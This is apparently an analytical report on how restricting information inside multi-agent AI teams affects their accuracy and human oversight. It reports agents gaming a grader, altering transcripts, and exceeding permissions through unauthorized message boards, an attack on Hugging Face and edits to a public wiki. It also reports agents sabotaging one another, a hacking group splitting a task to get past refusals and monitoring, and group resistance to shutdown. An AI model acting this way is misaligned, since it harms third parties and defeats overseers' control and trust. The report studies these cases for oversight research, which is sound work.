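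Anthropic compared the agents with two simple rules. One averaged all the reports, and the other ignored a scout once two others had contradicted it. Newer models behaved more like the second rule. As the dishonest scout lied more often, Claude Mythos 5 still chose the right route about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%.

The experiment varied the rate of lying but not the number of sources, so it doesn't measure the effect of restricting channels. It does show that a restriction could stop agents from catching errors by comparing reports. In the ten-agent tree, if a group lead is wrong about another group, its workers have no second report to compare, however good they are at spotting contradictions.

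## What a team loses when information is held back

Visibility rules hold back useful facts along with false ones. How much the team loses depends on whether agents need each other's facts and whether they would have used them. Agents often make poor use of each other's facts even when they are free to talk.

### Hidden profiles

A hidden profile is a decision problem in which the facts everyone knows favour one option, but facts known only to individual members make another option better. Suppose the three group leads on the coding team have to choose a payment provider for the online shop, and every advantage counts equally.

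| Provider | Advantages all three leads know | Advantages only one lead knows |
|---|---|---|
| A | Lower fees, faster transfers, clearer documentation | None |
| B | Better record of reliability | Partial refunds (payments lead), more currencies (orders lead), searchable records (search lead) |

Each lead sees three advantages for A and two for B, so all three would vote for A. The full set of facts favors B, four to three. But if only one lead shares its private fact, the other two see a tie and the speaker still prefers A. If two share theirs, only the third lead prefers B. Everyone prefers B only if all three share.

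Agents in a team may never pool the facts they hold separately, because a fact that more members know has more chances to come up. Suppose three agents each hold one private fact, and each mentions any given fact it knows with probability 0.3. A fact that all three know comes up 66% of the time (1 − 0.7³), and a private fact 30% of the time. All three private facts come up only 2.7% of the time. Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, proposed that discussion samples information in a biased way like this, so groups often fail to pool what their members know. Collins, in *Group deliberation*, describes an experiment in which groups chose a student president. They picked the best candidate 83% of the time when every member had all the information, but rarely when the key facts were divided among them. In a 2012 meta-analysis, summarized in *Consilience*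 (2026), groups also spent much more time on common facts than on unique ones.

Anthropic gave groups of four agents problems of this kind, such as whom to hire or which property to buy. The agents discussed each problem and then voted for one of two options. Across 400 episodes per model, groups of Claude Mythos 5 chose the better option about 85% of the time. Groups of the other models did so 17% to 36% of the time, although a single agent with all the facts was right in nearly every case. Guessing would have been right 50% of the time, so for most models the discussion didn't overcome the misleading facts that everyone shared.

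*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) tested 15 models on 65 hidden-profile tasks. Groups were right 30.1% of the time, compared with 80.7% for single agents with all the facts. To find where the groups went wrong, the researchers changed how groups of four discussed 18 of the tasks.

| Arrangement | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
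|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| An extra agent summarizes the disclosed facts every round | 24.1% | 71.3% |
| Agents exchange facts and objections for two rounds, then decide | 80.0% | 72.7% |
| Every agent discloses all its facts in the first round | 92.6% | 98.2% |

The agents could use the facts once they had them, but they rarely brought them up. Telling them to share everything was much less effective than forcing disclosure. GPT-4.1 groups given that instruction were right only 46.7% of the time on three of the tasks. Larger groups also gained less from discussion, which raised accuracy by 35 points in groups of three and by less than one point in groups of seven, though the tasks differed between group sizes.

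The damage in these experiments came from dividing the facts among the agents at the start, as a visibility rule does. The agents could still message each other freely, but this mostly failed to repair the damage. A harness can use its log of reads to find documents that only one agent has opened, which the chair of a human meeting can't do. It could then ask that agent to report what those documents imply for the decision. The results for forced disclosure suggest that this might work, but neither study tried it.

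### Recombining divided data

Some tasks require agents to exchange much more than a few facts. In *Silo-Bench*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave each agent in a team an equal share of some data and asked for an answer that depended on all of it. To find the largest number, each agent only has to report its own maximum. To compute running totals, each agent needs a result from its neighbour. Sorting a list may require every agent to exchange data with every other. The agents had no assigned roles and communicated through direct messages, broadcasts or shared files, depending on the run.

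Across 1,620 runs with teams of 2 to 100 agents, the average success rate was 36.9% for DeepSeek-V3.1, 16.9% for GPT-OSS-120B and 8.2% for Qwen3-Next. For comparison, the researchers gave a single agent all the data. The table shows the results for GPT-OSS-120B, with the single agent's success rate first in each cell and the team's second.

| Data divided among | Largest number and similar tasks | Running totals and similar tasks | Sorting and similar tasks |
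|---|---|---|---|
| 2 agents | 96.7% / 82.0% | 90.0% / 62.0% | 80.0% / 41.0% |
| 10 agents | 76.7% / 51.3% | 73.3% / 22.0% | 60.0% / 9.0% |
| 50 agents | 33.3% / 18.0% | 30.0% / 6.0% | 26.7% / 0.0% |

If S₁ is the single agent's success rate and S_k that of a team of k, the share of performance lost to division is

1 − S_k / S₁.

For ten agents, this is 33% on the easiest group of tasks, 70% on the second and 85% on the hardest. The single agent also does worse further down the table because the total amount of data grew with the size of the team, and neither arrangement works well on the largest inputs.

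Liu and colleagues conclude that agents are good at exchanging information and bad at combining it, whereas Li and colleagues found nearly the opposite. Differences between the tasks may explain much of this disagreement, since weighing a few facts is easier than sorting a long list. The failures on Silo-Bench fit both accounts. In 37.2% of the classified runs, agents submitted an answer before hearing from enough other agents. In 28.6%, they had received all the data but still calculated wrongly. Silo-Bench is stricter than most real work because every agent had to produce the complete answer, while a coding team needs only one correct copy. The models tested also date from 2025.

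### Agents that don't know about each other

A restriction may keep an agent from knowing that others are working on the same thing. Anthropic asked three copies of one model to translate a Python program on a shared server, each into a different programming language. Each copy had its own machine, and none knew at first that the others existed. The researchers ran 120 four-hour episodes for each model.

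Every model soon assumed that somebody was obstructing its work on purpose. The agents disabled one another's accounts, ran scripts that kept killing rival processes, and planted malicious code disguised as another agent's. With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most episodes either ended with one agent locking the others out by force or never settled. Most episodes with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models settled within two hours. Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of its episodes, though in some, one agent first won by force and then restored the others' access.

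In many of the truces, agents apologized in files or in notes attached to code changes, removed their malicious code and asked for a human to step in. A truce could still leave users without what they had asked for. In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents held a contest between the three languages, and in one, the agent assigned to Rust looked for tests that would seem neutral but favour Rust. The losers then abandoned their users' instructions.

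The experiment had no comparison group of agents that knew about one another from the start, so it can't separate the effect of ignorance from that of contradictory orders. The sabotage also required agents to have enough power over the server to lock each other out. A harness that let only one agent at a time change the server would have prevented much of it without hiding any information. Even a team with strict visibility rules can give each agent a short list of who is working on what, and an agent that finds two conflicting assignments can ask a person which one is right.

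### Searching together or separately

Sharing information appears to help greatly in another of Anthropic's experiments, but the comparison is uneven. The researchers gave 45 agents a forum and the same prompt to look for security vulnerabilities in 15 open-source projects. The agents reviewed each other's findings, and a separate agent decided which were new and valid. The comparison group followed the usual approach, in which independent agents each search an assigned part of the code. With Claude Mythos Preview, the coordinating group found 266 vulnerabilities using 27 million tokens, and the independent agents found 21 using 6.5 million.

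That is about 102,000 tokens per vulnerability for the group and 310,000 for the independent agents. However, the independent agents were told to search only the core directories of each project, and about half of the vulnerabilities the group found were elsewhere. If we count only the vulnerabilities in the core directories but all of the group's tokens, the group used about 200,000 tokens per vulnerability. Anthropic considers the two methods comparable on this basis, and the remaining gap is uncertain because one side found only 21 vulnerabilities.

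Much of the group's advantage may therefore have come from being free to choose where to look. A designer could give independent agents the same freedom, although copies of one model might all choose the same places without a forum. The methods had only 12 discoveries in common. The independent agents used four times as many tokens as the group, but they found nine vulnerabilities that it missed. For a security team that wants to miss as little as possible, this is a reason to run some agents in isolation as well.

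*Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis et al., 2026) compares agents that shared a directory with agents that worked alone. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzles, a team of k communicating agents solved as many tasks as 4k independent ones, and the advantage grew with k. In another test, agents had to write the smallest program that could recognize handwritten digits with sufficient accuracy. Four communicating agents got it down to 1,957 bytes, compared with 3,160 for the best of four independent agents. The researchers add that independent agents may do better when computing time is short or when there is no clear measure of progress. Without such a measure, an agent has no good way to decide which of the other agents' ideas to adopt.

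### What isolation preserves

Agents that talk early may all settle on the same idea. Lattimer and colleagues use the term "idea basin" for a line of reasoning that a system settles into and doesn't leave, and they compare the effect to groupthink among people. The phased organization that did best in their mathematics test explored alternatives before a team checked the promising answers, which suggests that a team should have several candidates before its members scrutinize any of them together. In their ProgramLab test, the better structure depended on the task, so applying one set of visibility rules to every task will sometimes produce worse results.

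*Fork-and-Flush* (Papailiopoulos, 2026) reports that separate runs of the same agent on the same task often stall at very different scores, and that much more computing does not close the gap. Its remedy is to split the agent periodically into parallel branches that inherit all the files but start with an empty conversation. After a fixed period, the agent continues from the branch with the highest score. On 13 long research and engineering tasks, this did 66.0% better than a single run and 44.4% better than the best of several separate runs, for the same amount of computing. The branches lost only the conversation that had led to the current work, so a designer can sometimes gain variety without hiding any results. The method requires a score for choosing between branches.

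### The case for a single agent

A designer can avoid the losses from dividing information by not dividing the work. Anthropic's *Building agents* (2026) advises companies to merge many of their subagents into one main agent. That agent loads instructions and tools only when it needs them, so it has less to read at any moment without being barred from anything. In comparisons at several companies, this design frequently produced better work than a set of subagents, often at lower cost and with less delay. Anthropic cites Conway's law in complaining that too many companies copy their organization chart by giving each department its own subagent. KIberblick's *Anthropic rät von Subagenten-Wildwuchs ab* (2026), a German report on the article, adds that every handoff is a summary that loses detail, and that each department tests its own subagent while nobody measures the overall result. One customer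 found the single agent about twice as fast. The customers are anonymous, so outsiders can't check these comparisons.

Anthropic still recommends subagents for verification, parallel work and separate permissions, and for cases where a single agent performs measurably worse because its context has grown too large. Merging a payments agent with a customer-service agent could create one agent that both reads strangers' messages and can issue refunds, so an overseer may prefer to keep the two separate even if the team is slower.

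In *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*, Lyu, Yin and Zhang (2026) asked agents to build whole programs and checked the results with hidden tests. On randomly chosen tasks, letting the main agent use subagents raised the share of tests passed by about 1 to 5 percentage points and cost 2.6 to 3.8 times as much. At equal cost, a single agent did at least as well. On one hard task, rebuilding a database tool, a single GPT-5.6 Sol agent passed 47% of the tests and a team passed 77%. With one added instruction, to examine the original program thoroughly before writing any code, the single agent passed 75%. The newer GPT-6.1 Sol passed 88% alone, and subagents added only two percentage points.

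Separation did account for some of what the subagents contributed on hard tasks. When Lyu and colleagues regularly restarted a single agent with an empty conversation, it made faster early progress than one that kept its history. Teams also wrote more modular code, with more files and shorter functions, which may be easier to inspect. But the subagents all worked on the same files, so these benefits didn't require hiding any code from them, and dividing the program into modules sometimes broke it where the modules depended on one another.

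There is also a limit to how much time a team can save. Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Language model teams as distributed systems*, report that teams of models follow the classical laws of distributed computing. The best known of these is Amdahl's law. If a share f of the work can run in parallel, n agents can finish at most

1 / ((1 − f) + f/n)

times as fast as one. If half of the work can run in parallel, ten agents are at most 1.8 times as fast. For such a task, a designer would be accepting the losses from divided information in return for very little speed.

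### Where restriction is cheap and where it is costly

Restricting information does the least harm when each part of a job needs only a small, predictable result from the others. If ten agents count failed payments in ten log files, each can send one number to the lead and never see the other files. The team loses more as the amount of data that has to pass between agents grows, as in sorting. It also loses a lot when nobody can tell beforehand which agent will need which fact, as in choosing a payment provider. A handoff document can't solve that problem, because its writer would have to know which facts to include.

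A team loses more and gains less from restricting information when it can test its results well. In *Self-Organizing Agent Teams Learn to Reason Together*, Zou (2026) found that teams outperformed their strongest member by the most where they could tell correct reasoning from incorrect, with a correlation of 0.90 across eight benchmarks. In such work, hiding a breakthrough from colleagues wastes a great deal, and testing can reject many of the errors that sharing would spread. Strict visibility rules are therefore poorly suited to work on computer-checkable proofs, the clearest example.

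Business reports and product designs have no such test. Sharing probably helps less there, and early agreement is more dangerous, so isolating agents for a period loses less and protects more. But the hidden-profile experiments show that agents doing this work still need one another's evidence. For the payment provider, the harness could give all three group leads the same facts about both companies and hide their recommendations from one another until each had written its own.

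## What overseers and agents can see in a divided team

The losses from withholding information might be worth accepting if people could oversee a divided team more easily. With fewer channels, an overseer tracing a false belief has fewer possible senders to check, but may not find the mistake any sooner. Restrictions also limit what the agents themselves can notice, including signs that the team is doing something harmful.

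### How to measure legibility

To test whether structure makes a team's work easier to follow, researchers could plant the same mistakes in teams that differ only in their visibility rules, then give the logs to people who don't know where the mistakes are. They could measure how long each person takes to find the cause, how often they name the right agent and step, and what share of the messages they have to read. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, suggests a similar exercise for companies, in which reviewers reconstruct a finished piece of work and the company records their accuracy, time, missed handoffs and confidence. Confidence matters because a reviewer who confidently blames the wrong agent may do more harm than one who admits to being unsure.

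Research on failure attribution tests how well models can identify the agent and step responsible for a team's failure. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, a dataset of 184 failed runs from 127 agent teams. An algorithm generated 126 of the teams. People designed the other, Magentic-One, in which a lead agent directs a fixed set of specialists.

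The dataset defines responsibility by asking what would have saved the run. Let τ be the original run, and let Z be 1 if a run fails and 0 if it succeeds. An error by agent i at step t is decisive if

Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ^(i,t)) = 0,

where τ^(i,t) is the same run with that one action corrected and the later steps adjusted to match. If several errors qualify, the earliest one counts. Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling the failures, or 27 minutes per failure, and marked 15% to 30% of their labels as uncertain.

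Models were much less accurate at tracing failures through logs than a busy overseer would need. GPT-4o named the agent responsible for the failure in 53.5% of cases when it read the whole log at once, and the exact step where the failure arose in 14.2% when it read one step at a time. Random guessing would have averaged 21% for agents and 12% for steps. Accuracy fell as logs grew longer, and on logs of 93 to 130 steps the models almost never found the right step.

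An approximate answer could still save some reading. For Magentic-One, the model came within five steps of the error 43% of the time. Suppose an overseer reads the 11 steps around the model's guess in a 100-step log, and reads the rest only if the error isn't there. At that rate, the overseer would read about 62% of the log on average. The model's verdicts were more useful in aggregate, because they correctly identified which of Magentic-One's agents caused the most failures.

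Part of the difficulty was that the Who&When logs contain what each agent wrote but not everything it had read. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* that the missing inputs make at least 21% of the failures impossible to attribute reliably. Their dataset, TraceElephant, records 220 failures with every agent's inputs and instructions. With the full record and the correct answer to the task, a diagnosing agent named the right agent in 66% of cases and the right step in 30%. With only the agents' outputs, the figures were 54% and 17%.

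The missing inputs probably matter more in a divided team, because its agents work from different material. If a payments worker breaks a rule about currencies, it may have read the rule and failed to follow it, or the harness may never have shown it the rule. An overseer needs a record of what the worker read to tell these cases apart.

If a reviewer misses an error it was supposed to catch, Chen and colleagues hold the reviewer responsible, whereas Who&When would usually blame the agent that made the error. Adding a reviewer can therefore change which agent is blamed for the same mistake.

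#### Tracing information and checking its use

Methods for attributing failures have improved since 2025. *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that, with Claude Opus 5, accuracy on the generated teams in Who&When was 71% for identifying the agent responsible for a failure and 55% for identifying the step. On Magentic-One, the figures were 64% and 29%.

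Knowing where an agent's information came from helps an overseer only a little. *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) gives the example of a team looking for the two birthplaces of US presidents that lie farthest apart. A program correctly returned Braintree and Honolulu, but the next agent misread this as Honolulu and Quincy, and the mistake reached the final answer. A map of who told what to whom would lead an overseer to the program's output but wouldn't show that the agent had misread it.

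Guo and colleagues gave a diagnosing model a map of which steps depended on which. Across four sets of runs, the map changed the model's accuracy in naming the faulty step by −0.3 to +3.5 percentage points. Also checking how each agent had used its sources added another 2.4 to 3.4 points on every set. Fixed channels give an overseer something like the map at no extra effort, but these results suggest that the overseer would still have to do most of the work of finding the faulty step.

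The map did help in choosing which handoffs to check. On three of the sets, checking only the most likely handoffs worked at least as well as checking all of them and took 13% to 23% as many checks. However, the model read the whole run before giving a verdict.

### Whether structured teams are easier to diagnose

None of these studies isolated the effect of a team's structure, but they tested their methods on several kinds of team. Some of the runs come from Who&When Pro, a larger successor to the first dataset. According to *ReCast* (2026), it contains 12,326 failed runs from 15 agent frameworks. Its developers inserted an error into runs that had succeeded and kept those that then failed, so the step that caused each failure is known for certain. The diagnosing models in the table did not have the correct answer to the task.

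| Dataset and study | Team | Source of the error | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When (Guo and colleagues) | Generated for each task | The agents | 66.7% | 54.0% |
| Who&When (Guo and colleagues) | Lead and specialists (Magentic-One) | The agents | 58.6% | 31.0% |
| TraceElephant (Chen and colleagues) | Generated for each task | The agents | 58.8% | 24.7% |
| TraceElephant (Chen and colleagues) | Lead and specialists (Magentic-One) | The agents | 61.5% | 26.4% |
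| TraceElephant (Chen and colleagues) | Single agent | The agent | 56.8% | 27.3% |
| Who&When Pro (Guo and colleagues) | Lead and specialists (Magentic-One) | Researchers | 84.0% | 80.9% |
| Who&When Pro (Guo and colleagues) | Fixed sequence (MetaGPT) | Researchers | 65.4% | 65.4% |
| Who&When Pro (Guo and colleagues) | Debate (DyLAN) | Researchers | 59.2% | 56.6% |

The last three rows seem to favour a team with a lead agent, but scores also vary with the source of the error and the length of the run. Magentic-One's score for steps was 81% when researchers had inserted the error and 31% when the agents had made it, a bigger difference than any between team structures. On its runs with inserted errors, accuracy was 79% for runs of four to seven agent steps and 56% for longer ones. Guo and colleagues also scored the debate team more leniently, accepting any turn by the right agent in the right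 round.

TraceElephant provides the fairest comparison, because its generated teams and Magentic-One worked on questions from the same two benchmarks and made their own mistakes. The results for the two differ by less than three points, which could easily be chance. Chen and colleagues also assigned blame to functions of a single agent, such as planning and tool use. This was no easier than assigning blame within the teams, though the single agent did different tasks.

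The diagnosing agent had particular trouble locating Magentic-One's early errors. Among the third of failures that began earliest, it found the right step in only 8% of cases, compared with 52% among the third that began latest. Chen and colleagues suggest that a mistake in dividing up the task may not become visible until work fails much later. A lead agent's mistakes may therefore be both the hardest to trace and the ones that reach the most agents.

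These studies measured models. None compared how long people took to diagnose the same failure in differently organized teams, so they neither confirm nor rule out the claim that restricted channels help a human overseer.

### Agents that see only a harmless part

An agent that sees only a harmless-looking part of a task has no reason to object to the whole. The sociologist Diane Vaughan described a related problem among people in her 1996 study of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart shortly after launch in 1986. She used the term "structural secrecy" for the way an organization's structure can keep its members from understanding what is going on, even when nobody is hiding anything. The night before the launch, engineers at the company that made the booster rockets warned that cold weather could stop the rubber seals from working. Their managers overruled them, and top NASA officials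 never heard of the dispute because the rules allowed people at a lower level to settle it.

Division of labour can have the same effect on agents, and people can exploit this deliberately. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a hacking group it calls GTG-1002 had used Claude in an espionage campaign. According to Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, the group had Claude split the campaign into tasks that looked harmless, then gave them to other copies of Claude. This got around both the models' refusals and Anthropic's monitoring. A model that would refuse to join an attack has little reason to refuse a routine technical task when it can't see the task's purpose.

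#### Organizations of agents

A team can also behave badly when nobody is trying to mislead it. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared teams of agents to a single agent running on the same model. In 10 of the 12 tasks, a consultancy had to advise a client whose business goals conflicted with ethics. The researchers based these tasks on real cases in which US regulators had punished companies. For example, a regional bank wanted to raise its profits, which Countrywide Financial had done through discriminatory lending. In the other two tasks, programmers built a news recommender that could gain views by promoting misinformation, and a system that could save money by leaving patients with sepsis untreated.

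On average, the teams did better than the single agent on business goals and worse on ethics. A model graded the consultancy's proposals from 1 to 7 against the principles Anthropic has published for Claude. With Claude Opus 4.1, the single agent scored 2.92 points higher than the teams. Some of that gap arose because single agents refused more often, and a refusal counts as perfectly ethical. Among the proposals that addressed the client's request, the gap was 2.27 points. Human raters who didn't know which proposals came from teams also found a gap.

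Shen and colleagues attribute the gap partly to compartmentalization, in which agents thought about narrow parts of the problem and lost sight of ethical limits on the whole. Agents that behaved well also failed to correct the others. When some agents refused to take part, the others stopped emailing them and carried on, so the refusals often did not reach the final proposal.

The comparison is between a team and a single agent, so it doesn't show what closing channels within a team would do. Changing how many colleagues each consultant could email made little difference to the scores. The gap may therefore come more from dividing the work, and from the agents' readiness to go along with one another, than from a lack of channels. Adding reviews alone didn't close the gap. A designer could try attaching the purpose and ethical limits of the whole task to every brief, and having the harness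 send each refusal directly to a person so that colleagues can't work around it.

#### Stopping a group

A similar problem arises with corrigibility, an agent's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down. Anderson reports that Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond show that a group of agents can fail to be corrigible even when each agent is. As an invented example, suppose each of the ten coding agents stops when an overseer tells it to, but also has instructions to keep the service running and restarts any colleague that has stopped. An overseer who stops the agents one at a time will never stop the team, although no agent has disobeyed an order. If each agent sees only its own part, perhaps none will notice that the group is resisting the overseer.

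### A leader the workers can't see

Some designs hide the lead agent from the workers. *Invisible Orchestrators Suppress Protective Behavior and Dissociate Power-Holders* (Fukui, 2026) tested the effect in 365 runs with five copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Depending on the run, the team had a leader everyone knew about, a hidden leader or no leader. The hidden leader edited and redistributed messages, which reached the workers as policy updates from the system. Fukui also varied whether the agents received a long list of ethical principles.

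In 180 runs, the agents discussed increasingly coercive demands from the system that managed their shared home. Fukui measured what he calls dissociation by counting actions and keywords:

D = z(m) + z(p) − z(s),

where m is the share of an agent team's actions that were private monologue, p the number of protective words, s the number of sexual words, and z the distance from the average in standard deviations. When agents had the ethical principles, D was 0.98 standard deviations higher with a hidden leader than with a visible one (95% confidence interval 0.48 to 1.55).

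Private monologue made up 44% of the hidden leaders' actions and 11% of their workers', a difference of 3.56 standard deviations. The workers used it half a standard deviation more than agents in leaderless teams. Regardless of leadership, the ethical principles reduced agents' use of words that indicate deliberation by 1.02 standard deviations and their references to other agents as individuals by 1.27.

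These effects are large, but their meaning is unclear. The hidden leader had instructions to work behind the scenes, so it's hardly surprising that it wrote more in private. "Dissociation" is measured here by counting words, and the count rises when agents use more protective language, which might be a good sign. The visible leader also summarized the discussion instead of editing it, so the two conditions differed in more than visibility.

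In the other 185 runs, the teams reviewed a software specification, and all 125 teams whose specification had planted errors found at least one. Fukui concludes that checking only the output would miss the effects of a hidden leader. However, the reviews were scored by keywords, and all 60 reviews of a specification without planted errors also contained some of those keywords, so the test was too easy to show whether hidden leadership affects the quality of the work. The study still gives an overseer a reason to log what a lead agent writes privately and how it edits other agents' messages.

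### An overseer who reads across the team

An overseer who gets copies of every group's records from the harness may notice that two harmless-looking tasks add up to a harmful one, which no single agent can see. The overseer has to combine the records because, according to Anderson, Makins and colleagues found that monitoring each agent separately fails when someone has split up a harmful task. Anderson also recommends that the monitor be a different model from the agents, ideally from another family, so that they are less likely to fail together. None of this helps if the overseer is misusing the team, as in the GTG-1002 campaign, where the attackers directed the agents and already knew what the tasks added up to.

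Reading a whole team's text takes a lot of time. In the earlier example of a lead with three groups, the six workers processed 300,000 tokens, or roughly 225,000 words, which would take 15 hours to read at 250 words a minute. Anthropic's 1,000-agent proof of Fermat's Last Theorem produced about 2 billion tokens in 28.7 hours. At the same reading speed, that is about 100,000 hours of reading, so about 3,500 people would be needed to finish it in the 28.7 hours the agents worked. Diagnosing failures would take additional time. Zhang and colleagues' experts needed about 27 minutes per failure, and at that rate a team with 100 failures a day would require about 45 hours of expert work daily.

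Reviewers who face more decisions than they can examine come to trust the system too much, approve requests by reflex and eventually lose the skill to judge them. Reid and colleagues call this oversight saturation. Their report recommends setting a maximum load for each reviewer and tracking how long requests wait for approval, how long reviewers spend on each one and how often they overrule the agents. If the load passes the limit, the company slows the agents down, pauses less important ones or adds reviewers. Software can approve low-risk, reversible actions. To test the reviewers, the company can slip known errors into their queue and count how many they catch.

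The overseer also needs a searchable record. Reid and colleagues recommend logging every action and handoff under an identifier unique to each running agent, since otherwise two copies of one model would look the same in the log. Each handoff would list the sender, the receiver, the task and its purpose in a fixed format. A graph would show how information moved, and other tools would search, group and summarize the records. These summaries can lose caveats just as a lead agent's can, so each should link to the original text. All of this assumes that the agents haven't falsified the transcripts.

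Even a complete and accurate record may not contain a single step that decided the outcome. Reid and colleagues point out that harm can come from many actions that were each reasonable, in which case only the agents as a group are responsible. They suggest deciding in advance which person answers for the system, rather than relying on finding an agent to blame afterwards. Their report lists possible controls but does not test how well they work.

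An overseer who understands a mistake must also be able to stop it. Reid and colleagues describe the AI Village, a public experiment in 2025 in which four agents from different companies were organizing an event. One of them, OpenAI's o3, invented a list of 93 contacts. When it asked Claude Sonnet to look up the list, Sonnet created an empty file with a matching name, and the other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. People could see what had happened and repeatedly told the agents that there was no list. The agents kept searching over four days, each spending more than eight hours, until a person stopped them.

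Reid and colleagues therefore want reviewers to have the authority to pause work, withdraw tools and undo actions. Stopping a lead agent should also stop every agent it has started, and each agent should have a time limit so that it shuts down even if the order to stop never reaches it.

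## Channels that agents open without permission

A visibility rule works only if agents have no other way to reach one another. A channel opened without permission defeats the rule and leaves the overseer with a log that looks complete but isn't. In the summer of 2026, agents at OpenAI built such channels on a large scale.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 cybersecurity tasks. In each task, an agent has to break into software through one specified weakness and bring back some data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents in separate sandboxes so that they would work alone. But they all installed software from the same internal service, and some of them used it to post messages that other agents could read.

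Two staff members of METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, investigated at OpenAI's offices. METR reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the board between July 8 and July 13. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Roughly 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

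Most of the agents that looked for help had tasks they could not do. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), but these made up 93% of the tasks mentioned on the message board. The board began when one agent decided that its task was impossible, noticed that other agents were using the same service, and left a request for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

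The agents soon worked out how to produce the flag for any task. But they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym, and believed that the grader would also check their transcripts and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI's grader didn't check transcripts, so they could have submitted their flags and passed. Instead, hundreds of agents spent days looking for ways to fool a check that didn't exist, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find clues about how the grader worked. Isolating the agents should have kept this false belief from spreading, but they passed it to each other through the board.

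#### How the agents organized themselves

About ten hours after the board began, another agent arrived with the same task as the board's founder and a larger computing budget. The founder sent it a handoff file of findings, and the newcomer became an important coordinator. It sent hundreds of assignments, about 10% of those on the board while it was active. Recipients often passed on parts of the work, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received a job that traced back to this coordinator. Most assignments came from other agents, though, and others led the attack on Hugging Face.

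The agents developed rules for sharing work. A file or job could have an owner. An agent could ask the others to hold off, or it could announce a plan and invite vetoes. In one case, a shared file disappeared while its owner was silent. A teammate with a copy looked at how the group had handled a similar case, announced a countdown, and restored the file when nobody objected. The owner later thanked the teammate. The rules didn't always work well. One agent allowed about 40 seconds for vetoes of a risky plan and went ahead when nobody replied. After an agent accidentally posted under another's name, at least 19 agents started signing their messages, but one agent acted on a signed order without checking the signature.

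Some agents also took risks for the group. The coordinator appointed recruiters to find agents with little budget left and persuade them to try experiments that could end their runs or make them fail their tasks. One agent tried to delay such an experiment but apparently gave in when a colleague argued that its score was already lost and that the result would save hundreds of others.

OpenAI believes this behaviour grew out of training in which agents could delegate work through an official collaboration tool. It reports that serious cases of unauthorized sharing became more common over the course of one training run that contributed to the research model. Training a model to work well in a permitted team may therefore also teach it to look for teammates when it is supposed to work alone.

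#### Refusals and altered records

533 agents were active on the board during the attack, and more than 90% of them joined in. Agents often recognized that the attack was outside their task. One decided it was malicious and stayed out, and OpenAI describes others that withdrew. Some had doubts but didn't act on them. One agent paused because it thought the next step would do unauthorized harm, then continued when another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline.

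No agent told a person what was happening. METR found that between three and six considered it, and some of these saw no way to do it. One agent asked the board for permission to email a dataset's owner. Another agent vetoed the email as social engineering, and the first obeyed. The board could therefore restrain its members as well as encourage them, though METR found that ethical concerns rarely changed what agents did.

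The agents also tampered with the record. METR found that agents had disguised their commands or altered the output in at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts (about 7%). These were small and obvious tests, and the agents' stated aim was to fool the automated grader, not people. METR could not rule out that it had missed subtler changes. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see, yet METR found altered output in transcripts that OpenAI had supplied. The two statements may refer to different logs. Either way, an overseer needs at least one record that the agents cannot change.

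#### Limits of the investigation

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment but accepted free use of its models. They focused on July 7 to 13, which left out the earlier message boards and most of a later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI supplied the data and could remove confidential details from the report. METR estimates that it had data on slightly more than 90% of the agents' activity on the main board.

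That was far too much for three people to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse most of it, even though agents running on the same model had joined the attack. The model made mistakes and often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about, and METR can't rule out that it lied. The counts of agents and messages are fairly reliable because the investigators could check samples against the raw data. The agents' aims are less certain. For example, an analysis agent found that 97 of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time were interested in the grader, but the investigators didn't have time to check its classifications closely.

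### Messages left in public places

In another case, OpenAI's agents used DseWiki, a German-language wiki for programmers unrelated to the company, as a message board for roughly two months, according to Fortune (2026). They traded answers to their tasks and techniques for getting around restrictions. Reuters reported that outside researchers found more than 15,000 edits by AI agents on the wiki. The agents had permission to read the internet but not to write to it, and found a way to write anyway, according to the researchers, quoted in Clark's *Import AI 472* (2026). OpenAI has acknowledged the incident. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that volunteers have since found more sites where agents gathered.

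The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found similar behaviour, on a much smaller scale, in its own tests. Its August 2026 *Incident Report* described 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise with seven models. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of these actions had nothing to do with coordination. The most serious was an attempt to get malicious code into an open-source project by using fake identities to pressure its maintainer.

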